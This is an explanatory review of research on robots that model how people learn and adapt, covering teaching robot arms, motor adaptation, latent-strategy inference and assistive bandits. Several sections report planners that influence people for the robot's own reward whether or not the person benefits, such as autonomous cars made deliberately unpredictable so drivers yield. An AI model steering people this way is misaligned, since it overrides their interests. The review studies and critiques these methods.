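This kind of assistance could stop someone from learning. In the lag example, the person expects no lag, so the program would cancel it. They would then see a lag of 0 on every trial, so m would stay at 0, and they would be just as wrong about the lag when the program was switched off. Reddy and colleagues treated beliefs as fixed and did not test for this effect.

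### Fitting a belief that changes

Tian and colleagues wanted the robot to correct the person's belief, so they needed to know how it changes. They left the learning rule almost completely open:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(0), everything the person has seen and done so far)

Their data are recordings of people getting used to an unfamiliar robot. Each recording contains the robot's positions x and the person's commands u, but not θ. Likelihood fitting then finds the f and θ(0) that maximise

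Σ log P(u(t) | x(t); θ(t))

summed over every moment of every recording.

An exact solution is computationally infeasible. To calculate how probable a command was, the computer has to find the best way to steer under the person's belief at that moment, which is itself a planning problem. The belief changes at every step, so the planning problem does too. With 50 recordings of, say, 100 steps each, one pass through the data would require solving 5,000 planning problems, and fitting f takes many passes. To determine which way to adjust f, the computer also has to calculate how a small change in θ would alter each solution.

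Tian and colleagues get around this with a *linear-quadratic approximation*. They assume that the person imagines a machine whose next position is a linear function of its present position and the command:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

They also assume that the person's cost at each step is Q·x² + R·u², where x is the distance from where they want the arm to be. Q is how much they mind being off target, and R is how much they mind effort. (With several dimensions, all four letters stand for matrices.) The best command is then always a fixed multiple of the distance:

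u = −K·x, with K = A·B·P / (R + B²·P)

P measures the total future cost of being off target. It is the positive solution of the *Riccati equation*, a standard tool of control engineering:

P = Q + A²·P − (A·B·P)² / (R + B²·P)

Suppose A, Q and R are all 1. A person who believes their commands take full effect (B = 1) will give commands equal to 62 per cent of the distance. If they believe their commands have half that effect (B = 0.5), they will compensate with commands equal to 78 per cent of the distance. Under the softmax rule, actual commands follow a bell curve centred on these values, so the average over many commands indicates what the person believes about B. The probabilities now come from a formula, and other researchers had already worked out how P changes with A, B, Q and R, so a computer can fit f by gradient descent.

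The inference depends on knowing the person's costs. Someone with the correct belief (B = 1) who minds effort only about a third as much (R = 0.36) would also use commands of 78 per cent. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot knows what the person is trying to do and how they weigh effort. Errors in the choice rule can distort the fitted learning rule, as a later section discusses.

The approximation also assumes that the person ignores the robot's own contribution and treats their current estimate as certain when choosing a command. The modelled person therefore never tries a movement just to find out how the arm responds, unlike the bandit players who explore.

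Tian and colleagues use a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, for f. At each step, it receives the position, the person's command and the next position, and predicts the person's next θ. For the arm, θ is four numbers that describe how strongly the arm responds to commands and how it drifts. They train the robot's policy by reinforcement learning against the fitted model, as Dezfouli and colleagues did in their work on button presses.

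### Tests on simulated learners

Researchers can check θ only in simulated learners. Tian and colleagues generated 50 demonstrations for each task, using random robot actions so that the data covered varied experiences.

The simulated person had to learn physics in two tasks, the drifting arm and a version of Lunar Lander in which they had to keep the craft upright. A *gradient* learner adjusted θ a little after every observation. A *threshold* learner did the same but ignored any observation that called for only a small adjustment. For both types, the transformer's prediction of θ came closer to the true θ as the fit to the commands improved, even though the transformer never received θ during training.

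The robot that planned with the fitted rule did about as well as one that knew the true rule. Learners corrected their beliefs significantly faster with its help than with random pushes or no help. In three of the four combinations of task and learner, it also stopped intervening once the learner's belief was accurate enough, because further pushes would only have reduced its reward.

The lag example shows how a threshold learner can get stuck. If the learner ignores any gap smaller than 0.3, natural trials take m to about 0.74 and no further. The robot can get the learner past this point by exaggerating the lag to 2.05, so that a fifth of the gap is exactly the correction needed. One such trial would be enough here, but the simulated arm robot never stopped intervening with its threshold learner. Tian and colleagues explain that it had to keep exerting effort because the learner did not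 respond to small discrepancies.

The simulated learners differ from people in what they learn from. As written in the paper, the gradient rule moves the learner's θ towards values that would make the executed command a better choice. The learner therefore treats the command as an expert's demonstration, rather than learning from the difference between the movement it expected and the one it saw. This may make a robot that contributes good commands look more helpful than it would be to someone who learns from prediction errors. The transformer could represent either kind of learning, so this limits the test more than the method.

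In two other simulated tasks, the person understood the arm but had a poor goal or plan. In one, the person wanted to put an object in a tray without noticing that the tray was too full. In the other, the person reached straight for a cup, although the robot knew that an approach from above was less likely to fail. The simulated people learned by either the gradient rule or Bayes' rule. The robot's reward depended only on doing the task well with little interference, not on changing the person's mind.

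The robot that planned with the learning rule changed people's minds. It pushed harder at first, after which the person agreed with it and needed less help. Tian and colleagues compared it with a *static* assistant, which treated the person's goal as fixed. The static assistant did not push hard enough to change the person's mind, so the two kept pulling in different directions. After repeatedly being penalised for this conflict, the assistant stopped pushing and carried out the person's commands.

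In these examples the robot has better information than the person, since the tray is full. But the robot would do the same calculation if the person just liked the other tray better, as long as the robot's reward favoured its own choice. Tian and colleagues assume that "the robot knows best", which the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories gives reason to doubt.

### The experiment with people

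For the real arm, Tian and colleagues fitted the transformer to 12 people who learned to steer it without help, then tested the robot's teaching on ten others. Participants had to guide the arm's hand to four points on a table, tracing a diamond. Each used two versions of the arm, which drifted along different axes of the table. The robot taught them on one version and left them to learn alone on the other, with the order varied between people. Participants gave three demonstrations of about a minute with each version, and a practice round with the normal arm came before each one.

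The researchers could not measure what people believed, so they measured the squared distance between each person's command and the best command for the arm's true behaviour. Commands were closer to the best ones with teaching (F(1,19) = 12.943, reported as p = 0.001, though this F value corresponds to about 0.002). After the robot's early exaggeration, people's paths became straighter than those of people learning alone.

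Participants' ratings of how easy the arm was to control by the end did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.689), nor did their ratings of how well they understood it (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that people had too little time with the robot to notice a difference. Participants may also have adapted their hand movements without any change in what they could consciously report, as in the experiment where people's hands turned away from a cursor they had been told to ignore.

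The experiment shows that a policy computed from a fitted learner model can improve people's commands while the robot is helping, but not that people learned to steer the arm without help. The robot's command made up half of every movement, and Tian and colleagues report no test without it. People may have partly learned to steer the arm in combination with the robot's commands.

The study also included no comparison with a robot that simply exaggerated the drift for the first few seconds, so the contribution of the fitted model is unknown. The model also had to extrapolate. In the simulations, the training data included random robot actions, but the 12 people had only seen the arm's natural drift, so their data didn't show how anyone responds to an exaggerated one.

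Finally, the study had only ten participants, all with technical backgrounds. The statistical analysis included a random effect for the direction of the drift but apparently not for the person, so it may have treated repeated measurements from the same person as more independent than they were. The result is a promising first demonstration, but it needs a larger replication with a test afterwards.

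### Fast and slow adaptation

Research on human movement gives a reason to run that later test. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, found that people adapt to a disturbance through two processes at once. The fast process responds strongly to errors but fades quickly, and the slow one responds weakly but lasts. *Behaviourally driven closed-loop beta-tACS enhances beta activity and motor behaviour* gives a version of this model in which each process follows the same kind of equation as Liddy and colleagues' reaching data, with its own retention factor A and sensitivity to error B. The fast process has the larger B and the smaller A, and the person's total correction is the sum of the two.

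If the fast process has A = 0.6 and B = 0.2, and the slow one has A = 0.99 and B = 0.02, a single exaggerated trial with an error of 4.5 raises the fast process to 0.9 and the slow one to 0.09. The total is 0.99, almost the lag of 1 that the person needs to learn. But if the next five trials produce no error, the fast process shrinks to 0.07 and the total to about 0.16, so the person loses most of what they learned. A planner with these equations would use more trials to build up the slow process.

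The two-process model also predicts *spontaneous recovery*, which no model with a single number can produce. Suppose a person adapts to a disturbance for a long time and then trains briefly on the opposite one until their total correction is back at zero. The slow process may be at 0.4 and the fast one at −0.4. If the experimenter then holds the visible error at zero, the fast process fades first, and the total rises to about 0.3 after three trials. The person starts correcting for the original disturbance again, although nothing has reminded them of it. In a model with a single number, a correction of zero would stay at zero when there is no error. Smith and colleagues confirmed spontaneous recovery in people's reaching movements.

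Tian and colleagues' transformer receives the whole history, so it could learn to behave like two processes. But the state in their planning problem contains only the physical situation and the current θ. A policy based only on those would treat a complete beginner and the person about to show spontaneous recovery the same way.

The model is also relevant to their experiment, since each participant learned one drift and then another. Forano and Franklin (2020), in *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation*, note that in the basic two-process model, learning a new task erases the old one, while people can learn two opposing disturbances at once if a cue distinguishes them. The practice rounds with the normal arm were meant to reset participants' expectations, but they may have removed only the fast part of the learning. Varying the order of the conditions spreads any leftover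 learning across both but does not remove it.

*Computational neurorehabilitation*, a review of models used in movement therapy, cautions that nobody knows how many separate memories are involved. It also distinguishes learning from performance, since what people can do during practice may differ from what they retain.

### How much exaggeration people can use

Therapists and movement scientists were exaggerating people's errors long before Tian and colleagues' robot arrived at the same strategy. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes an experiment in which healthy people learned to walk against a robot's forces, and adapted faster when the robot briefly amplified their errors. In *Visual error augmentation enhances learning in three dimensions*, people reached while seeing their movements reversed. Those who trained with exaggerated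 errors performed better, and their advantage persisted after the exaggeration stopped, which has not been shown for the teaching arm.

The linear rule in the lag example implies that an error five times as large produces five times as much learning. People don't seem to learn that way. According to *Error Fields*, exaggerating errors has mild benefits in many tasks but harms learning outside a suitable range, and people adapt less to errors that are very large or seem spurious. In *Visuomotor Learning Enhanced by Augmenting Instantaneous Trajectory Error Feedback during Reaching*, Patton, Wei and colleagues (2013) rotated people's view of their hand by 30 degrees and compared amplifying their errors by 2, amplifying them by 3.1 and adding a constant offset. People learned faster than a control group with a factor of 2 and with the offset. A lag of 5 in place of 1 is a much larger amplification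 than any in that experiment, so a careful planner would spread the learning over several trials, even if its equation predicted that one was enough.

Irregular exaggeration may also do harm by slowing people's adaptation. In *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation*, random forces on people's hands slowed their adaptation, mainly by impairing the fast process. The overall adaptation rate fell from about 0.7 without added forces to 0.4 with weaker ones and 0.2 with stronger ones. A robot that exaggerates on only some trials could have a similar effect if people can't see a pattern in the exaggeration.

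### Teaching without a model of learning

*AToM* (2025), a paper on predicting how people move around robots, objects that Tian and colleagues' method assumes a true value for the person's internal model to approach, when there is none. This objection is fair for people's tastes and partners, but not for the drifting arm, where there is one.

Two studies of driving do not model the learning rule. They build on the *zone of proximal development*, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) let novices drive a simulated racing car with and without automated help, then coached them on the skills where the help made the most difference. In a study with 50 people, this coaching led to better driving than independent practice.

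Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, apply the same idea to each situation a driver might be in:

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The planner steers the driver towards situations with a high score while still trying to do the task well. The paper cites Tian and colleagues' linear-quadratic model as an example of a strong assumption about the student. That is a fair description of their choice rule, but their learning rule was a flexible neural network.

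Unlike Tian and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues tested people without help before and after practice. Thirty people drove laps of a simulated racetrack and another thirty practised parallel parking. For each task, ten people practised alone, ten with ordinary assistance that blended their input with an expert's, and ten with the new planner.

On the racetrack, the planner's group improved their lap times about five times as much as the group with ordinary assistance. People who practised alone improved their times even more, but they had over twice as many collisions while practising, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than that of the planner's group. In parking, the planner's advantage was clearest from a starting angle that people had not practised, where they improved more than seven times as much as people with ordinary assistance. The comparisons are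 small, and all the tests took place within about an hour.

The learnability score could also be high for a situation far beyond the student. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such a situation will score low because help makes little difference there. This holds if the help is weak, as in their simulations, where the expert had 10 per cent of the control. In the driving experiments, however, the expert had 80 per cent during ordinary assistance, and the racing scores are based on data from help at that level. An expert with so much control could rescue a driver from a situation they had no hope of handling alone, which would raise the score. The score measures only how much the rescue helped, whereas a learner model could in principle predict whether the driver would learn anything from it.

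## How people revise their strategy over repeated encounters

A driver who lets the same autonomous car merge on three mornings may decide to block it on the fourth. The driver has changed how they deal with that car without learning anything new about how it moves, unlike the people who steered the drifting arm. They may have made the decision at home, where the car couldn't observe them.

Models of this kind describe the person by a strategy z, such as "yield" or "pass". It usually stays the same during an encounter, and the learning rule turns it into the next one:

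z(i+1) = f(z(i), what happened in encounter i)

Here i counts encounters. The planner sees only what the person does, so z is a *latent strategy*, which it has to infer.

### Switching to the robot's way

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) models a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot can go through facing the door, which gives its sensor a clear view, or facing away from it. At each step, both partners choose which way to turn the table. It moves only if they agree, so when they disagree, one of them has to give way.

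The *Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model* assumes that a person can switch strategy at any step and remembers only the last few steps. The person takes the direction the robot chose most often in those steps to be its strategy, and switches to it with probability α, their *adaptability*. Otherwise they keep their current strategy, apart from an occasional random action. If α = 0.4 and the robot keeps insisting on its direction, the person resists each move with probability 0.6, so the chance that they switch within three moves is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent.

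An average α for the whole population would predict people's behaviour poorly. If half of all people had an α of 0.8 and the rest never adapted, the average would be 0.4, but only about 50 per cent would switch within three moves, and further insistence would persuade almost no one else.

The planner estimates α, the probability that a person will switch to the robot's strategy, separately for each person. Nikolaidis and colleagues used five possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, all equally likely at first. The first disagreement doesn't change the estimate, because the person has not yet seen what the robot is trying to do. After that, one refusal to switch lowers the predicted chance of a switch at the next move from 50 to 25 per cent, and a second lowers it to 17 per cent (ignoring random actions).

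Suppose the robot's way is worth 15, the person's way is worth 10, and each step of delay reduces either value by 10 per cent. Insisting once more is worthwhile only if the chance that the person will switch is above about 22 per cent. The robot should insist again after one refusal and give way after two.

The length of memory that the model assumes a person has also matters. In a pilot study with 30 people, the model assumed a memory of one step, and in 23 per cent of the pairs the person and the robot kept switching directions without settling on the same one. The robot had just tried the person's original direction, so when the person returned to it, the robot wrongly inferred that the person was adapting. The later experiments used a memory of three steps.

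### Adaptability changes with experience

In the main experiment, 69 people recruited online clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. All of them had initially chosen the arrangement that the robot did not prefer. With the adaptive planner, 57 per cent ended up using the robot's preferred arrangement, compared with 26 per cent of those whose robot learned their preference by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to adapt to it to finish. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than this third robot, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and they were no more satisfied with it.

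In a second experiment, 43 people did the task in two parts, and the experimenters reset the robot's estimate of α in between. Everyone who had adapted in the first part followed the robot's way again. Those who had held out trusted the robot more after it gave way. Nikolaidis and colleagues had expected this trust to make them more willing to adapt, but only 13 per cent of them switched. This group had also become more confident that they could complete the task, probably because their own way had just worked.

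A third experiment followed the table task with a new one, in which the person and the robot had to pass each other in a hallway. Of the people who had not adapted to the robot in the table task, 79 per cent did not adapt in the hallway either, while only half of those who had adapted did so again. One participant expected the robot to move aside as it had before, "so I stood my ground". A robot that gives way to a stubborn person may therefore make them more stubborn, which a model with a constant α cannot represent. But the experimenters did not assign people at random to robots that gave way, so some of the gap may reflect lasting differences between people.

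People can also adapt without copying the robot. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Nath and others model a person who chooses the best response to the robot's action but may misjudge what the robot can do. As the robot's actions reveal its abilities, the person revises their estimate of the rewards, which changes their best response. The robot's planner chooses between demonstrating an ability and taking the best action given what the person currently believes. In an experiment with people, teams performed better with this planner than with policies that assumed the person would adapt completely to the robot.

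### Learning the strategies from data

A designer can easily list the strategies for a table that turns only two ways. For harder tasks, *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to find them. An *encoder* takes the robot's positions, actions and rewards from one encounter and produces eight numbers that represent the partner's next strategy.

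Nobody can observe the partner's true strategy, so the encoder has no correct answers to learn from. Instead, it trains together with a second network, the *decoder*, which uses the eight numbers to predict the robot's movements and rewards in the next encounter. These predictions improve only if the eight numbers capture whatever about the partner affects the robot.

The robot's policy also receives these numbers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise

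Σᵢ γⁱ × (total reward in encounter i)

where γ discounts later encounters. As with the exaggerated drift, influence is not an explicit goal. The policy learns to influence the partner because some of the partner's strategies lead to more reward later.

In one simulation, a robot chases a hidden target on a circle. If the robot finishes a round inside the circle, the target then moves a short way clockwise, and if it finishes outside, the target moves counterclockwise. A version trained to maximise only the current round's reward goes straight to the target every time. The full version deliberately overshoots or stops short, which keeps the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point, where the robot can reach it quickly.

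Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the place where the other robot had last blocked. After training, the full version blocked 91 per cent of shots, while a standard reinforcement learner with no encoder blocked 44 per cent. When given a bonus for blocks on the left, the full version drew 41 per cent of shots to that side. The maximum was 50 per cent, because this striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

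The only person who played against the system was an expert who followed the same rule as the robot striker. The expert faced the version without long-term influence, which blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard learner. The full version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when people's shots were imperfect. The experiment therefore shows that the robot could anticipate a person who followed a rule it had trained on, but not that it could influence people.

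### People who react in different ways

Xie and colleagues' encoder uses only one encounter, so it works best if every partner revises their strategy in the same way. In 2022, Parekh, Habibian and Losey introduced RILI ("Robustly Influencing Latent Intent"), a method for more varied partners. Parekh and Losey extend it and test it on people in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*.

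In one task, a person and a robot each pick one of five blocks, and the robot tries to match the person's choice. The person can be one of three kinds. A collaborative person picks the block the robot chose last time, a competitive person picks the one farthest from it, and an independent person goes through the blocks in order. Suppose the blocks are in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and last time the robot picked 2 and the person picked 4. A collaborative person will now pick 2, but a competitive or independent person will pick 5. If the robot picks 2 again this round, the competitive person will pick 5 again in the next round, while the independent person will go back to 1.

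The robot needs to know which kind of person it faces because the same action can have opposite effects. If it wants the person to go to block 5, it should pick block 5 to attract a collaborative person, but block 1 to drive a competitive person there. An independent person will ignore either choice.

RILI trains a single predictor for all kinds of people, with the kind of person as an input. One network summarises each encounter as a strategy z. A second network takes several successive strategies and outputs p, a description of how this person tends to change strategy. The predictor uses p, z and the record of the latest encounter to estimate the next z. The policy also receives a measure of how uncertain these estimates are, so it can take a safer action when the person is hard to predict.

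Parekh and Losey tested RILI on 22 people in a virtual game of tag. The person hid somewhere on a circle, and the robot had to guess where. The robot started with no training and played 15,000 rounds in total, without any signal when a new person took over. It caught people 37 per cent more often than a robot using Xie and colleagues' method. By the end, people were hiding in the half of the circle nearer the robot's starting point more often than they did with the other robot.

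These results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The test statistic for catches (Z = −12.8) is far larger than this test could produce from 22 people, so the analysis must have treated individual rounds as independent. Each robot also carried its learning from one person to the next, so there was only one training run per method.

The block task was a more realistic test of how fast the robot adapts. RILI and the older method each trained on 10,000 encounters with simulated people, then played 30 rounds with each of 11 real people. RILI matched the person's choice more often than the older method for 10 of the 11, which is good evidence even if the rounds aren't independent. The older method picked the middle block 87 per cent of the time. Its reward depended on how close it came to the person's block, so the middle was the safest choice when it couldn't predict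 the person. However, the experimenters asked participants to keep to one pattern throughout, so the task did not test whether RILI could follow someone who changed how they reacted.

Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on the average cost with new people from the same population:

expected cost ≤ measured cost + √((D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

Costs run from 0 to 1. N is the number of people the robot has already met, each with their own way of reacting. D measures how far training has moved the robot's estimates of z and p from their starting distribution, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With 22 people and δ = 0.05, the last term is at least 0.34 even if D is zero. The guarantee is therefore loose until the robot has met many people, and it doesn't cover people from a different population.

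### When a person learns what to expect

RILI can detect that someone has become more competitive, but its formulation treats such a change as random. The people who stood their ground in the hallway seem to have changed because of what the robot had done. The unified framework of Sagheb and colleagues includes this effect by adding a second hidden variable, φ, which describes how the person reacts to the robot:

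person's action = π(s, z)

next z = g_short(s, both actions, z, φ)

next φ = g_long(s, both actions, φ)

Here s is the physical situation and π is the choice rule. At first, a driver's φ might be "slow down when the car merges". After the car has merged in front of the driver many times, φ might become "speed up when the car merges". The planner's state now contains s, z and φ, so the planner can account for how today's merge will affect the driver's reaction next week. If φ never changes, the framework reduces to the methods that use only latent strategies.

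Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if it changes the person's policy and increases the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits.

The first test of the framework used simulated drivers. Each driver normally responded to the autonomous car, but started acting first if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. A crash made the driver cautious again. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed these drivers more than a Stackelberg planner did and had fewer collisions. The planner's φ represented exactly these two ways of driving, so the simulation shows how useful a correct model can be, but not whether people behave this way.

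### Staying hard to predict

A person can exploit a robot once they know what it will do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, therefore tested robots that make their actions harder to anticipate. The later paper on the unified framework shows how to derive such a robot by a simplification that looks only one step ahead. The robot receives its usual reward plus

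λ × (the person's uncertainty about the robot's aims)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit if someone thinks both answers equally likely, and 0.47 bits if they are 90 per cent sure of one.

In the experiment, 11 people walked across a room to collect blocks while a drone flew across their path. A Stackelberg drone always backed away at the same distance from the person, while a less predictable drone sometimes backed away early and sometimes only when the person was very close. Over 25 crossings, the less predictable drone spent significantly less time backing away. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that it made people yield. But the time a drone spends backing away depends partly on its own rule, since a drone that waits longer may back away less even if people walk exactly as before. The Stackelberg drone backed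 away more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, although not significantly (p = 0.09).

In a larger experiment, 20 people at a steering wheel met each of three autonomous cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the Stackelberg planner, the second used the same planner with random noise added to its actions, and the third used a near-exact solution of the unified framework. In both settings, drivers made less progress with the third car than with either of the others. The third car also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but not clearly fewer on the highway.

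Noise alone was evidently not enough to have the same influence. Drivers also rated the noisy car as easier to predict than the third car, perhaps because they could infer little from its wobbles about whether it would yield. The statistical tests compared averages over all 30 encounters, so the evidence that the influence lasted comes mainly from examples of the cars' paths at the start and end.

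### Balancing influence and trust

With this approach, people may not trust the car because they can't predict it. Mun and colleagues' newer controller, BAIT, addresses this side effect. In BAIT, z is how much weight the driver currently gives to making progress and to avoiding a collision. The slower variable φ is the driver's belief about the car, from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive), and z shifts towards progress as φ rises.

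BAIT tracks both variables with a *particle filter*, which is a set of weighted guesses. It keeps 20 guesses about φ, each with 50 guesses about z. At each step, every guess about z moves halfway towards the strategy that its φ implies, plus some noise. The filter then gives more weight to guesses that make the driver's last few actions probable under a softmax choice rule.

Actions are only indirect evidence of φ, so the filter also considers what the driver has seen the car do. It keeps a running estimate b of the driver's belief that the car will yield:

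b ← b + 0.25 × (y − b)

Here y measures how yielding the car's latest movement looks, based on the gap and how quickly it closes. The learning rule is the same as for the drifting arm, but with a different learning rate. If b starts at 0.5 and the car cuts in assertively (y = 0), b falls to 0.38 after one step and 0.28 after two.

The planner considers 100 possible sequences of actions and predicts how each would change φ. It rules out any that are too likely to end in a collision or a failed merge, and scores the rest with two costs:

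influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

H is the entropy of the driver's belief about whether the car will yield. The table shows both costs for three beliefs.

| Driver's belief φ | Entropy H | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (almost sure the car is assertive) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 (no idea) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 (almost sure the car is defensive) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

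A driver's uncertainty is best for influence but worst for trust. The main version of BAIT switches between an influence cost and a trust cost from one encounter to the next. It uses the influence cost if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and otherwise uses the trust cost.

In simulations with 30 artificial drivers and 20 merges each, drivers made an average progress of 1,534 units when the car used only the influence cost, 1,958 when it used only the trust cost, and 1,963 when it was predictably assertive. Mun and colleagues conclude that influence depends on being unpredictable, not on seeming assertive. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever their uncertainty stayed low for several steps, even if they were certain that the car was assertive. The result follows largely from that rule, and a real driver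 who was sure that a car would never yield might well let it in.

Thirty people then drove against the trust-only, influence-only and switching versions, for 20 merges each. They made more and more progress against the trust-only car as they learned that it would yield. The switching car held them back significantly more than the trust-only car did, and did not differ significantly from the influence-only car. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the trust-only car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the influence-only car. Median comfort, in the same order, was 5, 4 and 2. Switching therefore recovered some of the trust lost with the influence-only car, but median trust was still below the midpoint of the scale.

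Mun and colleagues also ran the switching version on a real vehicle, which repeatedly merged in front of a human-driven vehicle. The driver consistently yielded over ten encounters. The test shows that the controller can run in real time on a vehicle, but it included no comparison controller, so it doesn't show how much of the yielding was due to BAIT.

### Set by hand or fitted to people

Mun and colleagues list the values in BAIT's update equations, such as the learning rate of 0.25, but do not report fitting them to human data. They used the same values in the simulations and with the 30 drivers. At that rate, five one-second steps of consistent evidence would close 76 per cent of the gap between b and y, so the supposedly slow belief could change greatly during a single merge. The study provides no evidence that people's beliefs change this quickly.

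The reported errors in the filter's estimates of z and φ for real drivers are small. But nobody knows a real driver's true φ, so the errors were measured against reference values calculated from the recorded driving. The calculation favoured values of φ close to b, and values of z close to the strategy that φ implied. Because the reference values rely on the same assumptions as the filter, the two could agree even if the drivers' beliefs followed some other rule.

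The filter's predictions of where the cars would go are a more independent check, but Mun and colleagues don't compare them with those of a simpler predictor. The drivers rated how well they could anticipate each car, which measures their confidence but not whether they expected it to yield. If the experimenters had asked drivers before each merge how likely the car was to yield, they would have had a record of φ that did not depend on the model and could have fitted the update equations to it.

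## Mistaking a learner for someone who already knows

A planner can avoid modelling how people update their beliefs by assuming that their beliefs stay fixed and treating them as noisily optimal. This *static* assumption is a common default. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), most recommender systems that infer users' hidden tastes treat those tastes as fixed.

### Reading too much into a choice

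Suppose a person tries two options once each. Each try either succeeds or fails, and beforehand every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person then picks the option that did better, or tosses a coin if they did equally well. The results differ half the time, and the person then picks the option with the higher success rate with probability 5/6. When the results are the same, the person picks it with probability 1/2. Overall, the person picks it with probability 2/3.

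Suppose an observer sees only which option a person picks, and assumes the person is noisily optimal, with a 5 per cent error rate. The observer will be 95 per cent sure that the picked option is better, but will be wrong one time in three.

More choices can make the overconfidence worse. Suppose the person keeps choosing whichever option has the better average, and picks the same one again. The observer treats this as independent evidence, raises the odds from 19:1 to 361:1, and is now 99.7 per cent sure. The correct figure is about 74 per cent, and it never rises above about 80 per cent however many times the person repeats the choice. One success on the first option and one failure on the second are enough to keep this person on the first option permanently, so a long run of identical choices may reflect very little experience.

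The static assumption becomes more accurate as people gain experience. This person would have to try each option nearly 80 times before their pick was right 95 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining mistakes would then be between options that were almost equally good.

### How a pair can get stuck

In the assistive bandit, where the person suggests an arm and the robot decides which one to pull, the static assumption can also stop the person from learning. A robot that always pulls the most-suggested arm does well with a noisily optimal person, but Chan and colleagues prove that it can fail with a *greedy* learner, who always suggests the arm with the best average so far. In some bandits, the pair has a positive chance of settling on the worse arm forever, so it is not consistent.

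The proof uses one arm whose average reward the person already knows and one they have to learn about. Say the known arm is worth 0.5 per round, and the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The person suggests the unknown arm first, and the robot pulls it. With probability 0.3 it gives nothing, so its observed average is zero and the person suggests the known arm next. Each arm now has one suggestion, and if ties go to the known arm, the robot pulls that one.

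The person learns nothing from this pull and suggests the known arm again, so that arm now leads by two suggestions to one. From then on, neither the person's averages nor the robot's choice can change, and the pair loses 0.2 per round forever. Averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, the long-run loss is at least 0.06 per round.

Without a robot, a greedy person would also get stuck after that first failure, so the robot has only failed to help. The reserved rounds described earlier would solve the problem. A static robot can do more harm to someone who explores. If it mistakes an exploratory suggestion for a slip and pulls the usual arm, the person never gets the information they were looking for.

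Yao and colleagues describe a similar vicious circle in recommender systems. A small bias in the early recommendations affects what the user learns, which biases the user's choices and then the next recommendations. These errors accumulate, whereas random errors would average out with more data.

### Static help for simulated learners

Chan and colleagues measured the harm from the static assumption in the same simulations they used to test correct learner models. The table's first column of figures gives the same readability score as before, computed for a static observer (a log-density, with zero for an observer who has seen no choices). The second gives the change in total reward when a robot trained to help a noisily optimal person helped each learner instead.

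| Learner | Static observer's score | Change in reward from static help |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | −0.23 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.13 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, with noise | −0.30 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.20 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, the static observer would have estimated the rewards better by ignoring the learner's choices. The score of −0.30 means that watching the learner lowered the probability density it assigned to the true rewards by about 26 per cent. The static observer scored 1.55 with a person who was noisily optimal, so the method works well when its assumption is true.

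A robot that assumed the learner already knew what to do reduced the reward of four learners, though only slightly for Thompson sampling. The ε-greedy learner lost the most, presumably because the robot overrode its exploration. A robot with the correct model of this learner had helped it.

The noisy upper-credible-limit learner gained from static help even though the static observer did worst at estimating the learner's rewards. Much of this learner's randomness is noise, and a robot can reduce that noise by following the person's usual suggestion, without understanding how they learn. So a planner may still be useful when its estimate of the rewards is poor. When the person and robot took turns, or the robot moved first, static help was again worse than no help in almost every case.

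The opposite mistake, expecting a noisily optimal person to learn, sometimes reduced the benefit only slightly. The static robot raised this person's reward by 1.46, while robots trained for Thompson sampling and upper-credible-limit learners raised it by 1.24 and 1.28. But the robot trained for the Gittins learner lowered it by 3.09, so it isn't always safer to assume that people are learning.

### Early mistakes in longer tasks

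Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied simulated people who learned by trial and error to move around a grid of 25 squares. Two of the squares gave rewards, and an observer tried to infer the size of each reward from the person's movements. The two sizes had 25 possible combinations, so the observer started by giving the true one a probability of 4 per cent. An observer who assumed that the person followed a fixed policy still gave it barely more than 4 per cent after 181 attempts at the task.

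When Giles and Chan assessed the attempts one at a time, later ones were less misleading because the learner was by then behaving more as the observer expected. But an observer who combines all the attempts keeps the errors from the early ones. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before collecting their data, as researchers often do. In this experiment, the opposite mistake of treating a person with a fixed policy as a learner was about as harmful.

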